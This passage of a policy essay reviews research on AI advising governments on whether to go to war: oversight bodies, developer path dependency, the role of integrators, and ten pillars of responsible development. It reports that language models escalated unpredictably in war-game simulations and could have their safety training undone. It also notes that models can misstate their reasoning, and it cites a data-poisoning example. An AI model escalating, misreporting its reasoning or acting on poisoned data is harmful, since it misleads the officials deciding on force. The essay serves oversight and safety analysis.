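The ethical guidance that Sienknecht wants from the body carries a similar danger. Erskine worries that decision-support systems will make judgements about whether a war is permissible seem more certain than they should. A panel of ethicists could do the same, and a minister would have better grounds for deferring to them than to a program. It would be safer if the body reported the evidence, the error rates and its members' disagreements, but never declared a strike "approved". The minister would then have to write down her own reasons for going ahead.

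### Other remedies from the same project

Davis, a sociologist, would give the experts more power. Her "experts-in-the-loop" are senior officers and intelligence specialists who serve as core decision-makers and have enough technical training to understand what the AI contributes. She thinks relying on people with mainly technical skills is inadequate. She would also ban any automation of decisions on whether to resort to force, which goes further than Sienknecht's ban on autonomous weapons. Davis's experts have the causal power that an adviser lacks, but voters cannot remove a general. A reasonable compromise would let the experts decide what the evidence means and leave the decision on war to elected leaders.

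Heng, a public policy scholar in Tokyo, focuses on the people who read AI output. He wants governments to train analysts in "futures literacy", the skill of thinking through several possible futures, and to restructure their institutions so that somebody routinely challenges AI-enabled analysis. In Australia, he would put this "challenge function" in the defence department's net assessment work, which compares the country's military position with other countries' positions. His proposal would probably prevent more mistakes for less money than a new oversight body, since Northland needed only one person to ask how often build-ups end in war. It would do less to establish who should answer for any remaining mistakes, unless the challenger was a named official.

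Osoba proposes a minimum standard of AI governance for military organisations, which he hopes will produce a culture of accountability. He agrees that technical explanations of how a system works will not solve the problem of accountability. A common standard would suit a large state better than a single oversight body would. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals. Each could build its own AI systems and send the president a conflicting assessment. One oversight body could hardly follow all 18, but it could check whether they met the same standard.

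Logan's proposal applies after a war has begun. She observes that Western bureaucracies produce documents, such as records of meetings, when they deliberate about war, and that people can later use these to hold leaders to account. If AI replaces some of the documented steps, the records may have gaps, so she turns to the rules of evidence in international criminal law. A working oversight body would leave better records, and an inquiry would have less need of her method. But a government in a hurry to fight might bypass the body or never create one, and Logan's is the only one of these proposals that does not depend on what that government did beforehand.

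## What must the people who build and install these systems know?

Northland's oversight body could have worked out the 28 per cent figure only if the developer had kept her test results and somebody had known to ask for them. Sienknecht's two articles with Chiodo and Müller are about what developers and integrators need to know.

### How early choices harden

Path dependency occurs when early choices restrict later ones because changing course becomes harder over time. In *Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency*, Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht (2024) argue that many developers have only a rudimentary ethical understanding of the AI they build. Minor flaws can then "spiral into harmful machine-made decisions", which could lead to war if the AI is used in decisions about military force.

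Northland's developer could have made such a choice in her first month. Suppose she has few records of large military exercises, so she trains the system without them and plans to add some later. Her team uses the same data to decide when the system should raise an alert. Designers then build the minister's screen around the alert, and the army writes procedures for responding to it. Each step is reasonable, but each makes the gap in the data harder to fix. By the time somebody asks about exercises, adding the records would mean retraining and retesting the system, resetting the alert and rewriting the procedures.

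The war could make the flaw worse. Anyone updating the system afterwards would find a record of a troop build-up followed by fighting, and might label the false alarm as a correct warning.

As a remedy, the three authors propose training organised around "10 pillars of responsible AI development". The pillars come from Chiodo and Müller's *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (2023), which sets out a process to follow throughout a project rather than a list of goals. Each pillar is a set of questions, about 25 in the manifesto's full version. The questions include what developers have told the system to optimise and who else this will affect.

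Chiodo and colleagues overstate the case when they claim that only this kind of training lets developers avoid harmful path dependencies. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, points out that armed forces often outsource development to contractors and limit what the eventual users can contribute. A well-trained developer might realise that she needed data on exercises but have nobody to ask for it. Training would still have some value, because she would know to report the gap.

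### The people in the middle

In "Integrators at war", published in January 2026, the same three authors add a group that most guidance on AI leaves out. They divide the people around a system by what they do:

- **Developers** create it. They include software engineers and data scientists.
- **Integrators** fit it into the existing structures of the military and government. They include project managers, lawyers, security specialists and experts on how people use machines.
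- **Users** act on its output. They include political leaders, generals and their advisers.

One person can belong to more than one group, although few people have the experience for it. Integrators need enough technical knowledge to tell a developer what is missing, and enough political and military knowledge to explain a forecast to a minister. Müller and colleagues call this a "sandwich position". They add that integrators go unnoticed when they do the job well, and that when something goes wrong, people usually blame a design fault or a user's error. NATO's summary of its AI strategy discusses developing and using AI throughout, but mentions integration only in relation to making different tasks work together.

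The authors' example of successful integration is the aircraft carrier. Aeroplanes existed from 1903, but the first pilot to land one on a moving ship did so only in 1917, and he died five days later attempting it again. Carriers needed further inventions, such as ropes to catch landing planes. The authors' example of failure is Japan's naval codes. In 1942 the Americans broadcast a false message about a water shortage on Midway, and the Japanese repeated it using their codeword for the island, which confirmed that Japan planned to attack there. The authors think better training for the codes' users might have prevented this.

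Müller and colleagues give a recent example that involves no AI. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed forthcoming strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a publicly available messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. An automatic contact suggestion had saved a wrong number on one official's iPhone. Nobody had hacked the phone, and the encryption worked. Müller and colleagues are sure that well-trained integrators would have noticed the danger of using an ordinary phone to plan an attack when it could not verify who a number belonged to.

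They are probably right, but the officials already had approved channels for secret discussions and chose not to use them. The case is at least as clear an example of experts being bypassed as of experts being missing. People can also say after any failure that a good integrator would have prevented it, so examples chosen in hindsight can't establish how much difference integrators make.

### From planning to maintenance

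Müller and colleagues describe what integration would look like if everyone did it well:

1. **Planning.** Political and military leaders describe a problem, and all three groups agree what the system should do. Integrators tell the users what is feasible and give the developers the background they lack.
2. **Development.** The three groups work with the intelligence services to find suitable data. Developers then build the model and test it rigorously.
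3. **Installation.** Integrators put the model into the decision process, check that it complements other sources of intelligence, and help users learn to interpret it.
4. **Maintenance.** Staff update the system, correct faults and keep a plan for shutting it down.

The authors want integrators involved from the planning stage, and path dependency is a good reason to do so. An integrator who joined in Northland only at installation would have inherited the lack of exercises, the alert and perhaps the minister's screen.

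### Why a decision to start a war is harder

Armies rehearse how they fight, and after each war they can study its many decisions about using force. But each war involves only one decision to go to war, usually against a new enemy, so the few earlier cases may be misleading. Müller and colleagues conclude that developers lack the data to train a system in the usual way, and they doubt that anyone understands these decisions well enough to build human knowledge into a model instead.

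Test results are also unreliable when they rest on few cases. If Northland's testers had only twenty build-ups that preceded attacks, a score of 95 per cent means that the system caught nineteen. A system that catches only 85 per cent in the long run would do at least that well in about one test out of six.

Integrators can't rely on ordinary product testing either, such as showing two versions of a screen to thousands of customers and comparing the results. A government has only a handful of users at the top, and an election may replace them all.

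Finally, it is rarely possible to prove that a pre-emptive strike was a mistake. The authors contrast this with cryptography, where users know what they want and a failure has visible effects, because the enemy reads the message and acts on it. Leaders who ask a machine for "the right advice" on war have no comparable way to find out that it was wrong.

This last problem is real but narrower than the authors suggest, because it applies only to forecasts that a government acts on by attacking. If the government waits, it will learn whether the predicted attack comes. Northland could have run its system for years on military build-ups all over the world without showing the alerts to any minister. It would have seen few real attacks, but it would have learned a great deal about false alarms like the one that caused its war.

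### The ten pillars

The paper adapts the pillars for integrators and users, giving each group its own version of the questions. It also rates each group's likely competence. The last column shows who, according to the paper, generally lacks awareness and could handle only very simple problems.

| Pillar | What integrators should ask | Who is weakest? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initialisation | Can we integrate this responsibly, and should we? | Developers |
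| 2. Diversity and perspectives | Do we understand our own limits and biases? | Developers |
| 3. Handling data and development | Did our suppliers obtain the data properly? | Users |
| 4. Data manipulation and output inference | Can users handle what the system produces? | Users |
| 5. Interpretation of the problem and its technical solution | What does the system optimise, and with what consequences? | Users |
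| 6. Communication and documentation | Who needs to know what we did? | None of the three |
| 7. Falsifiability and feedback loops | Could anyone show that our work is wrong? | Developers |
| 8. Explainability and safe AI | Can people understand and monitor the system? | None of the three |
| 9. Technical artefacts and processes have politics | What are the political effects, and why should anyone trust us? | Developers |
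| 10. Emergency response strategies | What will we do when something goes wrong? | Developers and integrators |

Developers and users share no weaknesses, which is the best argument for having someone between them. But Müller and colleagues base the ratings on their own experience with mathematicians and AI experts, from which they presumably learned more about developers than about presidents and generals. The rating for the tenth pillar is also awkward, because it means integrators are weakest at dealing with emergencies, where Müller and colleagues give them some of their most important work.

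### A government buys a language model

To show how the pillars work, the authors imagine a government that adopts an off-the-shelf language model because it is cheap and easy to use. The model translates, summarises, analyses and makes recommendations, all of which could affect a decision on war. The case is less hypothetical now that the American military has used Claude in the Iran campaign, though for targeting and planning rather than for deciding whether to go to war.

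**Should the government use it at all?** This is the first pillar, and Müller and colleagues think it matters more for decisions to start a war than for decisions within one, where the question is mostly how to use AI well. They draw a parallel with Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. They argue that the same duty should cover AI that advises on going to war, although a government could reply that a program for writing summaries is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. An integrator would also compare the model with alternatives such as building one in-house or keeping the existing process without a language model.

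Müller and colleagues' main evidence for caution is a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, who ran simulated war games in which copies of a language model played eight invented countries. All five models in the study escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Müller and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models can escalate suddenly and more than humans do. But the models played only against one another, so the games are weak evidence of how they compare with people. The models are also several generations old, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how current models would behave.

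Two of the study's other warnings may stay relevant longer. "Base" models, which have not yet had safety training, behaved worse than finished ones, and the safety training seemed easy to undo. An integrator should therefore test the exact version that the government plans to use, and test it again after every update. The tests should also cover risks other than escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, is a benchmark of legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in language models' military decisions.

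**How many safeguards will users tolerate?** The fourth and fifth pillars conflict. A buyer can adjust an off-the-shelf model with extra training but can't rebuild it, so biases in the original are hard to remove and the government needs human checks. Each check makes the system slower and more annoying to use. In a 2003 US military experiment with planning software, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible methods. A minister who dislikes the official version of a language model can use the public one on her phone, without the ministry's safeguards or logs. An integrator may therefore have to leave out a useful check so that people will keep using the rest.

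**Can anyone check the model's reasoning?** Under the eighth pillar, an integrator would make the model list the factors it considered, then compare that explanation with the model's internal reasoning, since language models sometimes explain an answer differently from how they reached it. The authors do not say how a ministry would inspect the internal reasoning. More practically, they also suggest that the government build a separate system to check the model's output against military, political and legal doctrine and tell users about any discrepancy.

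They also worry that automation will leave fewer people in a position to do what Stanislav Petrov did. On 26 September 1983, the computers at a Soviet early-warning bunker reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm. A second program might have caught the error too, but only if its designers had anticipated that kind of error.

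**What happens when the model fails?** According to the paper, an odd or novel exercise by a neighbouring country could be enough to make a language model fail, which is close to what happened to Northland. Under the tenth pillar, integrators would never let the model act by itself and would be able to switch off every copy at once. Several people would have to verify its advice independently before an attack. Weapons used in the first strikes could abort or self-destruct, diplomats would have a channel for calming the other side, and the government would have a policy on compensation for an unjustified attack.

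The requirement for independent verification might have saved Northland if the people checking had sources other than the alert. Three officials reading the same summary would add very little to the check. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude suggests that staff could use the off switch only if they had practised working without the model. The compensation policy would be useful whether or not Sienknecht's account of proxy responsibility succeeds.

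### Can an integrator say no to a minister?

Müller and colleagues concede that users' power and political will may override integrators' expertise. Politicians can reverse an integrator's decisions or dismiss one who works as an outside consultant. As a precedent, they cite the US Congress's purchase of Abrams tanks that the army did not want. Integrators who expect to be overruled or dismissed may stop raising problems, and then nobody else will know about them.

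The authors want integrators to have better contracts and higher standing, mandatory induction training, and regular discussions with users. In their brief for Erskine's policy report, they also ask for minimum standards, research on the imbalance of power between the groups, and clear rules about who is accountable when something goes wrong. These measures would help integrators deal with an impatient official, but a head of government determined to use a bad system could ignore them all. Giving integrators the right to report directly to Sienknecht's oversight body would do more, because it would put their warnings on record.

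There is also little evidence yet that the pillars would improve decisions on war. The authors say they have "tried and tested" them in industry, research and teaching, but they demonstrate them in this setting only with an imaginary case. They describe the pillars as a starting point from which others must develop specific guidance. A trial would not be difficult to design. Organisers could hide faults in a system, then have two teams of integrators each install it for a simulated crisis, one team with the training and one without. One fault could be poisoned data, such as the authors' example of millions of web pages containing "never attack country X". If the trained team found no more faults than the other, the questions would need rewriting.

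The basic idea of treating people and machines together seems sound even without such a trial. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) similarly argues that, for command in war, armed forces should aim for "cognitive fit" within teams of humans and machines rather than reliable models alone.

### The case for using AI anyway

Karina Vold writes that commanders rely heavily on intuition, which lets experts decide quickly but also leads to predictable errors. She suggests three ways AI could help. It could use data on terrain, weather and forces to compare many possible courses of action and rank them for a commander with little time. It could draw diagrams that help people picture a complicated situation. And it could use wearable sensors to warn people when they are too tired or stressed to think clearly. She gives the example of the White House on 12 September 2001, when the president's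 advisers had hardly slept.

Vold says explicitly that these are possible benefits, and she does not recommend that governments use the systems. Her proposals also avoid some of the problems that Müller and colleagues raise. Data on terrain and weather is plentiful, and people can check it. A system that estimates how long a bridge will take to repair doesn't need data on past decisions to go to war.

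The ranking is more worrying, because a list of ten ways to attack, in order of merit, could make attacking seem natural even if every entry is accurate. An integrator could reduce this danger by always including waiting and negotiating on the list, though their results would be harder for the system to estimate than those of an air strike.

Vold's brief in Erskine's report also gives integrators a reason to stay involved after installation. She warns that such a tool can become part of how its user thinks, so changing the tool or suddenly losing it can impair the user's own reasoning. A routine update to a language model could therefore affect a minister's judgement without the minister noticing.

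The fatigue monitor may be the most useful of the three ideas, because it doesn't require a machine to understand war. It would need the wearer's consent, which leaders may be reluctant to give. Its records would be very useful to a later inquiry, but few ministers would want one showing that they had been awake for thirty hours when they ordered a strike.
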